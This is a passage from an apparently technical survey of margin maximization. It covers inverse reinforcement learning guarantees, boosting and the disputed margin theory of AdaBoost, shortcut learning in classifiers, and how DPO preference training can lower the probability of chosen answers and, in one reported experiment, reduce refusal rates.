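The program returns the reward R̂ with the smallest norm among those that meet the constraints, so the norm of R̂ can't exceed 1/(β − ε). Its margins on the estimates are at least 1. Its true margins are therefore at least

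1 − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε) = (β − 2ε)/(β − ε)

This is zero or more whenever ε ≤ β/2, so an error of up to half the separability can't make the expert's action worse than an alternative.

In the example, the true problem has a β of about 0.48, so any error up to about 0.24 is harmless, and the actual error was 0.05. The linear program failed at the same error because it does not require the smallest margin to be above zero, so it could not tolerate an error in the wrong direction.

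A practitioner doesn't know β, but can compute ‖R̂‖₁, the norm of the answer. If ε‖R̂‖₁ is less than 1, the true margins are positive. In the example the norm is 2, so success would be guaranteed for any ε below 0.5. The practitioner can therefore check the result afterwards, given a reliable bound on ε. Komanduru and Honorio give such a bound, which depends on the number of observations and holds with high probability.

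### The experiments on random problems

To see how much this matters in practice, Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each, all with a discount factor of 0.1. They checked that every problem was strictly separable. For each one, they simulated trajectories with randomly chosen actions, estimated the transition probabilities from them, and gave the same estimates to both programs. They then tested the resulting rewards using the true transition probabilities. A reward counted as a success only if the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative in every state.

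The success rate of the support vector program rose with the number of samples and came close to 100% shortly after the number that is sufficient according to Komanduru and Honorio's theory. Ng and Russell's linear program succeeded far less often. On the problems with seven states, Komanduru and Honorio also tried Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning, which all succeeded far less often than the support vector program too. An appendix to the preprint contains runs on problems with ten states and ten actions, and runs with transition probabilities generated in a different way.

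Zero reward would pass this test, since all its margins are zero. The linear program's failures must therefore be non-zero rewards that met every condition on the estimates but broke at least one in reality, as in the worked example. They can't be cases where too high a weight produced zero reward. The test is also strict, because a reward that slightly breaks one condition counts as a failure, just like a reward that breaks them all. A problem with seven states and seven actions has 42 conditions.

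The comparison with the linear program is the fairest of the four, because both programs try to make the expert's policy optimal. Multiplicative Weights looks for a policy that performs about as well as the expert's and produces a reward only as a by-product. The Gaussian process method, like maximum entropy methods, uses a different model of the expert. Komanduru and Honorio note that this family of methods has a different objective and may not recover a policy that satisfies Bellman optimality. Multiplicative Weights and the Gaussian process method therefore scored poorly on a task they weren't designed for.

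How much data does the guarantee need? For a problem with n states and k actions in which any state can follow any other, the sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to

(n²/β²) log(nk)

The random problems had a β of about 0.0032, at which the expression comes to about 8 million for five states and 19 million for seven, before any constant factors. These numbers are large for such small problems, even though the low discount factor reduces them. The full bound contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, because errors in the transition probabilities accumulate over future steps. For seven states and the same β, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 would make the bound about 100,000 times larger. Such bounds are often pessimistic, so the method may need far less data. But the experiments don't show how the method performs when the distant future matters, as it does in most tasks that people want to learn from experts.

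Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then asked how many samples any method needs. They constructed a family of problems with similar transition probabilities, where a reward that works for one problem fails for all the others. A learner that can't tell from its samples which problem it faces has to guess. Below a certain number of samples, every method fails at least half the time on this family. In one version of the construction, this threshold grows in proportion to n log n.

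They compared the same five methods again on problems with seven states. All five succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound, and several improved only well above it. The choice of criterion therefore makes little difference when data are this scarce. For seven states and a β of 0.0032, their formula gives a lower bound of about 370 samples. The theory doesn't establish where the necessary number lies between that and the 19 million above. The experiment also supports the bound only loosely, because it used random problems and the bound concerns specially constructed ones.

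### When a strict margin asks too much

All of these results assume strict separability, which Komanduru and Honorio ensured in their experiments. Real problems can violate this assumption for ordinary reasons. If an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, then walking into the wall has the same effect as standing still. The constraint vector that compares the two actions is all zeros, so no reward can give one a margin over the other. Komanduru and Honorio exclude such duplicate actions by assumption. If a designer forgets to remove them, the support vector program has no solution, whereas the linear program still returns an answer.

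An expert whose goals change causes a more serious problem. Zhu and colleagues simulated a player who chases a target around a 48 × 48 grid. Each time the player reaches the target, a new one appears elsewhere. The player may go left through a square on one trip and right through it on the next, so no fixed, informative reward makes the whole record optimal. The model family is therefore misspecified, as defined earlier, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the linear program is likely to return zero reward. They instead divide the record wherever the target moves and fit a separate reward to each part, with conditions only for the states the player visited. Over 2,022 actions and 48 changes of target, the state with the highest estimated reward always matched the true target. However, they gave the program the times when the target moved, which it would normally have to infer.

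A *soft margin* relaxes the requirement more gently by allowing some margins to fall short of 1 but penalizing the shortfall. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a current version, in which the expert's action should beat each alternative by one unit and a slack variable absorbs any shortfall. This always has a solution, but the designer must again choose a weight. Suppose we add slack to the support vector program in the example, with a penalty of C for each unit of shortfall. If C is above 1.5, the answer is still (0, 1, −1). Between 0.5 and 1.5, it becomes (0, 0, −0.5), which leaves the second margin at zero and fails on the true vectors, as the linear program did. Below 0.5, the answer is zero reward. A designer who uses a soft margin should therefore check the individual margins as well as the total shortfall.

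Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) extend the strict version to environments with infinitely many states in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*. They still minimize an L1 norm and require margins of at least 1. Since a computer can't check every state, their algorithm checks a finite set and relies on the margins varying smoothly between those states. They prove that the algorithm returns a correct reward with high probability if the transition probabilities are smooth enough.

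They also observe that requiring separability is harmless if some reward makes the expert strictly optimal, because the problem is then separable for some positive β. This is true, but β can be tiny, and strict optimality can be a strong assumption in a continuous environment. If a driver brakes above a certain speed and accelerates below it, and the values of the two actions change smoothly with speed, the actions must be equally good at the switching speed, so no reward can give the driver's choice a positive margin there.

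Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, instead use a linear normalization constraint to rule out trivial rewards. Their method handles continuous states and actions, and they bound the error from using samples. But excluding trivial rewards is a weaker requirement than a positive margin, since the reward (1, 1, −1) in the example isn't trivial and still fails.

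### If similar performance is enough

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aim to find a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert's under the expert's own, unknown reward. On this view, it is a mistake to judge a reward by whether it reproduces the expert's policy exactly. Someone who wants a robot to drive well, for example, may not care whether it makes every choice the expert made.

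They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. The long-run value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates over time. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance by matching its feature expectations, without finding out what the expert wants.

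The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains a new policy on the corresponding reward, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. A designer can then pick a policy from the collection by hand, or the program can pick one at random, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

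Here the margin is used differently, to guide the search for the next policy and determine when the algorithm stops. Nobody treats the final weights as the expert's reward, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". A bad guess at the reward leads to an extra round of training. Like the support vector program, the algorithm maximizes the smallest margin rather than the sum, so beating one poor policy by a wide margin can't make up for failing to beat another.

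This change of goal removes some of the difficulties above. The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the desired accuracy, but not on how much better the expert's actions are than the alternatives. The expert also doesn't have to be optimal. In tests on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, two versions of the algorithm approached the expert's feature expectations at similar rates over about 30 rounds. The grid is much larger than any environment in Komanduru and Honorio's experiments. However, the algorithm needs a reinforcement learning solver in every round, and this comparison gave it the expert's exact feature expectations.

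For someone who only wants good performance, how much the linear program's failure matters depends on the expert's real reward. The agent trained on (1, 1, −1) departs from the expert in the second state. If the expert's real reward is (0.8, 1, −1), each departure loses 0.11 before discounting, compared with margins of more than 3 in the other state. If it is (0, 1, −1), each departure loses 0.95, nearly as much as the margin in the other state. Both rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio's test counts broken conditions and doesn't measure these losses, so we can't tell from their results how much performance the linear program typically loses.

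In their 2021 paper they reply that a reward that fails to reproduce the policy can be useless when the goal is to replicate what the expert does, rather than to achieve a similar value. Their criterion makes sense for a researcher who wants to predict an animal's choices, and Zhu and colleagues have similar uses in mind in psychology and neuroscience. But reproducing the choices doesn't identify the motive. The support vector program returns (0, 1, −1) for an expert whose true reward is (0.8, 1, −1), and the two rewards could lead to different actions in a new environment. Some later methods avoid having to choose one reward by returning the whole set that fits the behaviour.

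## Margin maximization in classifiers

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program failed when it maximized the sum of the margins but succeeded when it maximized the smallest margin. In classification, however, algorithms that maximize the smallest margin have often made more mistakes on new examples than an older algorithm that isn't designed to maximize it.

A classifier assigns labels to examples, such as "benign" or "malignant" to tissue samples. Its designers want a low *test error*, the share of examples left out of training that it mislabels. During training they can check only the training examples, and many classifiers may label all of those correctly. A large margin is one criterion for choosing among them.

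### Boosting and the margin of a vote

Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, builds the vote in rounds. It starts with equal weights on all the training examples. In each round it trains a simple classifier, often a small decision tree, on the weighted examples and gives it a voting weight of

α = ½ ln[(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)]

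Here γ, the *edge*, is the weighted share of examples the tree gets right minus the share it gets wrong. AdaBoost then multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by e^α, divides the other weights by e^α, and rescales. If a tree gets 80% of the examples right by weight, γ is 0.6 and α is 0.69. The update doubles the weights of the misclassified 20% and halves the rest, so each group ends up with half the total weight. The next tree therefore has to do better on the examples that the last one got wrong.

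With labels y of +1 or −1 and a tree's answer written as h(x), the margin of an example is

margin = y Σ αₜhₜ(x) / Σ αₜ

The margin of an example is the share of the voting weight behind the correct label minus the share against it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the vote is correct when the margin is positive.

*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) used margins to explain why AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. On a dataset of printed letters, AdaBoost's vote made no training errors after five trees, but the test error fell from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with 1,000, even though a vote of 1,000 trees is far more complex and should be more prone to overfitting. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% with five trees to zero with 100.

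They also proved that, with high probability and for every threshold θ above 0,

test error ≤ share of training margins at or below θ + a term of order √(d/(mθ²))

where m is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the individual trees, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The number of trees doesn't appear. The proof works like an opinion poll. If we draw a few trees at random, in proportion to their voting weights, and let them vote, they will nearly always agree with the full vote when its margin is large, just as a small poll can call a landslide. A huge vote with large margins is therefore close to a small, simple one. But the bound is loose, and Schapire and colleagues note that it only becomes meaningful with tens of thousands of training examples.

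### Algorithms that maximize the smallest margin

If large margins cause low test error, an algorithm that aims for them directly should beat AdaBoost. For a fixed set of trees, a linear program can find the voting weights with the largest possible smallest margin:

maximize ρ subject to yᵢ Σ αₜhₜ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ for every example i

with voting weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Grove and Schuurmans tried this in 1998, using trees that AdaBoost had already produced. According to Schapire and colleagues, experiments of this kind by them and by Breiman increased the test error "more often than not".

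Breiman's algorithm arc-gv (1999) pursues the same goal while it builds the vote. It subtracts ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] from AdaBoost's voting weight, where ρ is the smallest margin so far. If ρ is 0.3, a tree with an edge of 0.6 gets a voting weight of 0.38 instead of 0.69, and a tree with an edge below 0.3 gets none. Under suitable conditions, the smallest margin converges to the largest value any vote can reach. Breiman found that arc-gv raised the margins across the whole training set but still had a higher test error than AdaBoost in almost every case.

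Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison with 500 rounds of boosting, trees with 16 leaves, and ten random splits of each dataset:

| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
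| Ionosphere (radar) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

All the smallest margins are well above zero, so both algorithms fitted the training data perfectly, but arc-gv found a worse solution. The large ionosphere gap amounts to only about one and a half mistakes per split, because each test set had 36 examples. The result for the digits 1 and 7 is more reliable, with arc-gv making about 88 mistakes instead of 48 on 5,000 test examples.

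### Deeper trees and worse margins elsewhere

The bound depends on the complexity of the trees as well as the margins. Breiman tried to hold complexity constant by fixing the number of leaves, but Reyzin and Schapire found that arc-gv's trees were deeper. A deep tree reaches some answers through a long chain of tests, which can fit peculiarities of the training data. As a check, they measured how much worse individual trees did on test data than on training data. The gap was larger for arc-gv on all five datasets, for example 4.1 percentage points against 3.5 on breast cancer.

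This explanation fits some datasets better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths were almost identical and the gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

Reyzin and Schapire then switched to *decision stumps*, which are trees with a single split and so all have about the same complexity. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost had a lower test error on four of the five datasets, though the largest difference was 0.7 points. Arc-gv had a larger smallest margin on three datasets, but its average margin was much lower on all five, ranging from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost.

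For example, one vote might give nine training examples a margin of 0.6 and a tenth a margin of 0.05, while another gives all ten a margin of 0.1. The second has the larger smallest margin, but it makes nine confident answers doubtful to raise the margin on one hard example. If that example is mislabelled or unusual, the change doesn't help on new data. The smallest margin mattered more in inverse reinforcement learning because a single broken condition made the whole reward a failure, whereas a classifier's test error is an average over many examples.

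On the three datasets where arc-gv achieved a larger minimum margin than the other algorithm, the minimum was still slightly negative on average for both, so both misclassified some training examples. Arc-gv was therefore giving up margin on most examples to get closer to fitting the hardest ones, rather than breaking ties among classifiers that already fit the training data perfectly.

### The dispute over the margin distribution

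The stump experiment didn't address Breiman's other argument. He had proved a bound that depends only on the smallest margin and shrinks roughly as 1/m, whereas the bound of Schapire and colleagues shrinks as 1/√m. If a tighter bound is a better guide to what causes low test error, the smallest margin should matter more than the rest of the distribution, and arc-gv should have the lower test error.

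Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), in *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, replied with a bound that is always tighter than Breiman's. It allows a share q of the training examples to fall below a margin θ. They choose the q and θ that give the lowest bound, and call the resulting θ the *equilibrium margin*. Breiman's smallest margin is the special case where q is 0.

They ran both algorithms for 500 rounds with stumps on ten datasets. Arc-gv had the larger smallest margin on nine of them, but AdaBoost had the lower test error on eight and tied on one. The test errors never differed by more than one percentage point. On eight datasets, AdaBoost's equilibrium margin was at least as large as arc-gv's, with fewer examples below it, so the theory predicted that AdaBoost would have the lower test error. It did on six of these, tied on one and had the higher error on one.

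The equilibrium margin therefore ranked the two algorithms fairly well, but the bound behind it is too loose to explain their error rates. The bound can't be lower than q, the fraction of training examples below the equilibrium margin, and q was above 50% on every dataset. On breast cancer, q was 80% for AdaBoost, so the bound on its test error was at least 80%, while its actual test error was 5.2%.

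Wang and colleagues suggested a further test using an algorithm that improves the whole margin distribution. Martinez and Gray (2019) built one in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*. They keep the trees that AdaBoost produced and use a linear program to find new voting weights that raise every training margin by at least ξ, with ξ as large as possible. No margin falls, and because the trees don't change, greater depth can't explain the result.

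On the ionosphere data, with 750 four-leaf trees, this reduced the test error from 6.6% to 5.7%. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, with 500 trees of 16 leaves, it raised all the margins by at least 0.03 but increased the test error from 11.1% to 14.4%, about seven more mistakes among roughly 200 applicants. The equilibrium margin also improved, so the theory based on it also wrongly predicted a lower test error.

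Martinez and Gray compared the new weights with AdaBoost on 20 datasets, using four-leaf trees. By their count, the new weights won on two datasets and lost on two with 250 trees, two and three with 500, two and four with 750, and six and one with 1,000. The rest were ties, many of them uninformative because the linear program could often barely raise the margins. The experiment shows that larger margins throughout the training set don't guarantee a lower test error. It doesn't show that they usually raise it, and the results with 1,000 trees suggest the opposite.

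Theorists have also improved the bounds. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) proves the first asymptotically tight bound for a finite set of base classifiers. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote among three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error, and *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) uses a new margin bound to match the known lower limit on AdaBoost's error up to a constant factor. These results strengthen the case that large margins are enough for low error when data are plentiful. But the bounds only limit how high the error can be, so a classifier with smaller margins can still make fewer mistakes than one with larger margins.

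### Margins that nobody asked for

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can favour large margins even when the designer adds no margin term. It is a case of the implicit regularization described earlier. The usual training loss for one example is

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the label times the network's score, a margin that grows with the size of the network's weights. The loss falls as m rises but never reaches zero. After the network has labelled every training example correctly, gradient descent can therefore go on reducing the loss by making the weights larger.

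As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. If two examples have margins of 1 and 3, the first contributes about six times as much loss as the second. Multiplying all the weights by 5 turns the margins into 5 and 15, and the first example then contributes about 22,000 times as much, so further training is driven almost entirely by the examples with the smallest margins.

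In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry and colleagues proved that when a flat boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier makes the direction of the weights converge to the *maximum-margin* solution. Among weights of a given length, this solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to a broad class of deep networks. In Lyu and Li's experiments with small image classifiers, the margins, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after the training error had reached zero.

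### How a large margin can favour a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) discuss a classifier trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Shape always identifies the animal, so the classifier could ignore the background, but Nagarajan et al. explain why the maximum-margin solution may still use it.

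The argument describes each photograph with two numbers, one for shape and one for background. The shape number is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background number is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The classifier labels a photograph "cow" if its total score is positive.

| Training photographs | Shape | Background | Score from shape alone | Score from shape + background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
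| Cows on grass (common) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cows on sand (rare) | 5 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Camels on sand (common) | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Camels on grass (rare) | −5 | 2 | −5 | −3 |

Both classifiers label every training photograph correctly. The classifier that uses shape alone has a smallest margin of 1. The one that uses shape plus background has a margin of 3 on every photograph, which we divide by √2, the length of its weight vector, for a fair comparison. This gives about 2.1, the largest margin possible, so gradient descent gradually moves towards the classifier that uses the background. For a new cow with a shape score of 1 standing on sand, this classifier computes 1 − 2 = −1 and labels it a camel.

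The failure depends on the rare animals having clearer shapes than the common ones. If the rare cows also had a shape score of 1, and the rare camels −1, the maximum-margin solution would ignore the background. Nagarajan and colleagues give a reason to expect this difference in practice. They found that a maximum-margin classifier trained on image data needs larger weights as the training set grows, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. The large group of cows on grass is therefore likely to include some with faint shapes.

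Shortcuts can persist even where the maximum-margin solution avoids them, because gradient descent approaches that solution very slowly. The influence of the background shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the common images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the rare ones by ten to one. Copying doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut. The bias towards large margins was harmless here, and the networks used the shortcut because training stopped long before that bias took full effect.

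### Controlling the margin

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found another way that maximizing the margin can favor a shortcut. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut ten times as strong that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorized the exceptions from their noise, which gave a larger margin than using the reliable feature.

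Their remedy is to aim for equal margins instead of large ones. A shortcut raises the margin where it matches the label and lowers it where it doesn't, while the reliable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear task with fewer features than examples, a classifier with equal margins must use the reliable feature alone. One of their four training losses adds a penalty on large scores:

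loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + λm²

At λ = 0.1 this is lowest when m is about 1.2, so gradient descent no longer gains by pushing the margin beyond that.

They tested the four losses on bird photographs with land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour (CelebA), and online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity (CivilComments). They measured accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut such as waterbirds on land. In one setting they could use group labels to tune the training, and in the other they couldn't:

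| Dataset | Ordinary training, group labels | Margin control, group labels | Ordinary training, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset in both settings, which is good evidence that margin control helps. The size of the gain is less certain, because each figure averages only two runs and the accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights). Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both also keep the margins from growing.

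In the cow example, a loss that favours equal margins would make a linear classifier choose the shortcut, because shape plus background gives every photograph a margin of 3, while shape alone gives margins of 1 and 5. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem of Puli and colleagues because their reliable feature is equally strong in every example. Another option is to change the data. Puli and colleagues point out that giving the rare examples more weight in the loss doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, but that dropping some of the common ones can, at the risk of overfitting the smaller dataset.

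Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, tested whether large margins are the whole cause. They prove that as the penalty λ grows, a linear network's reliance on each feature approaches what it would be under squared error. Squared error already aims for equal margins, because (score − label)² is the same as (m − 1)². Yet it can still favour a shortcut when examples vary within each group. In their formula, if the centres of the groups lie at right angles and at a distance of 1 from the origin, the influence of a group's direction is

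π/(σ² + π)

where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the variance within groups. With shares of 90% and 10% and a variance of 1, the influences are 0.47 and 0.09, so the common group dominates by five to one. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91.

In a small nonlinear network with four groups of points, Lim and colleagues found that a strong penalty produced the same boundary as squared error, and that adding the penalty to squared error changed nothing. Their proof concerns an infinitely strong penalty, while Puli and colleagues tuned theirs, so it doesn't cast doubt on the measured gains. It may explain why worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds peaked at about 80% with margin control, since an imbalance between groups can favour a shortcut even when training doesn't reward large margins.

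## Margin losses in training language models on preferences

A classifier with a large margin has usually learned to label its training examples correctly, though it can still make mistakes on new ones. Training a language model on preferences can fail in a more basic way, because the margin between a good answer and a bad one can grow while the model becomes less likely to give either.

Preference training succeeds if the model gives answers people prefer. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The margin is DPO's whole objective, not a tie-breaker added to choose among solutions, and many different policies do equally well on it.

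### What a preference pair leaves open

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (the winner) and a rejected answer y_l (the loser). It shows which answer is better but not by how much. An excellent answer paired with a poor one gets the same label as a poor answer paired with a slightly worse one. The pair also doesn't specify how probable the model should make either answer.

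Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the same KL-regularized objective that RLHF uses. They rearranged the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, which leaves

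loss = −log σ(β[log (π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)) − log (π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))])

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The reference model doesn't change during training, so the loss depends on the policy only through the margin log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so cancelling it makes training much cheaper. But it also removes the only part of the formula that mentions the other answers. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B, and β = 1:

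| Policy | A | B | All other answers | A's probability ÷ B's | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1 | 0.69 |
| First trained policy | 70% | 10% | 20% | 7 | 0.13 |
| Second trained policy | 7% | 1% | 92% | 7 | 0.13 |

The two trained policies have the same loss on this pair, although the second almost never gives the answer that people preferred. The original objective would penalize the second policy far more, because its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.25, compared with 0.25 for the first. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point about DPO and a related method. Both methods control the ratio of two probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, so the best policy is usually not unique and the KL term fails to regularize the policy.

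### Why both probabilities can move together

Each step of DPO tries to raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why it often doesn't manage both. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change to the network's weights raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so that

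change in log π(y_w) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l) ≈ C(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

C is a positive number that includes the step size, and g_w · g_l is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. The chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if g_w · g_l is smaller than the squared length of each gradient.

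Suppose g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). Their squared lengths are 1 and 5, and their dot product is 2. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 2 − 5 = −3, in units of C. The margin grows by 2 while both answers become less likely. If we swap the gradients, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 3 and the rejected answer's by 1.

Either outcome can be harmful. If developers want a model to stop giving dangerous answers, making a rejected answer more likely defeats the purpose, even if the chosen answer gains more. If the chosen answers are correct proofs or the output of a stronger model, developers want them to become more likely, or at least no less likely.

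Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a dataset of summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries tended to fall. The rejected summary often had the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both fall. Methods with an extra term for the chosen summary consistently raised its log-probability.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, varying only the wording of the answers. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. With "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment" it became less likely, and its probability fell further when both answers ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, but those for the shared words were nearly parallel, so lowering the probability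 of a shared word in the rejected answer also lowered it in the chosen one. The condition above doesn't fully account for this result, because it predicted that the chosen answer would become more likely in the two longer versions too. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which treats each training step as very small, was too loose.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so when the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability during successful training. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

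In the first experiments, each model trained on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

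Training a language model to prefer one answer over another can make an opposite answer more likely, as a simplified example shows. The model represents its current state and each possible next word as lists of numbers, and a word becomes more likely when the state moves in its direction. Suppose a single number captures how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes" and away from both answers, because the subtraction cancels what they have in common.

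In OLMo, the reversal was brief. After 5 training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40 on average, but after 25 steps nearly all the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". The danger therefore depends partly on when training stops.

In a more worrying experiment with realistic answers, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, to refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and for these they generally used a reward model to choose the better one. Training lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on new requests fell by similar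 amounts. This happened even though the loss decreased as intended and nothing in the training data favored helpfulness at the expense of safety.

Using pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, drawn from a variety of models, prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues could also use the model's internal representations of the two answers to predict which pairs would cause displacement. Their score sums these representations for each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. It resembles the condition of Yuan and colleagues, in which the chosen answer's probability falls when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, groups of pairs with higher scores always produced larger falls. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the falls, so the shared words that mattered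 in the GPT-2 experiment are a poor guide to which real pairs are risky.

### Margins that stop at a target

Like the classification loss described earlier, the DPO loss for a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. If nine out of ten people prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference in reward is log 9, or about 2.2, but if the data include only one person's choice, the best-fitting difference is infinite and there is no margin at which training should stop.

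Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a method with a stopping point, identity preference optimization (IPO). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its loss for a pair as

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

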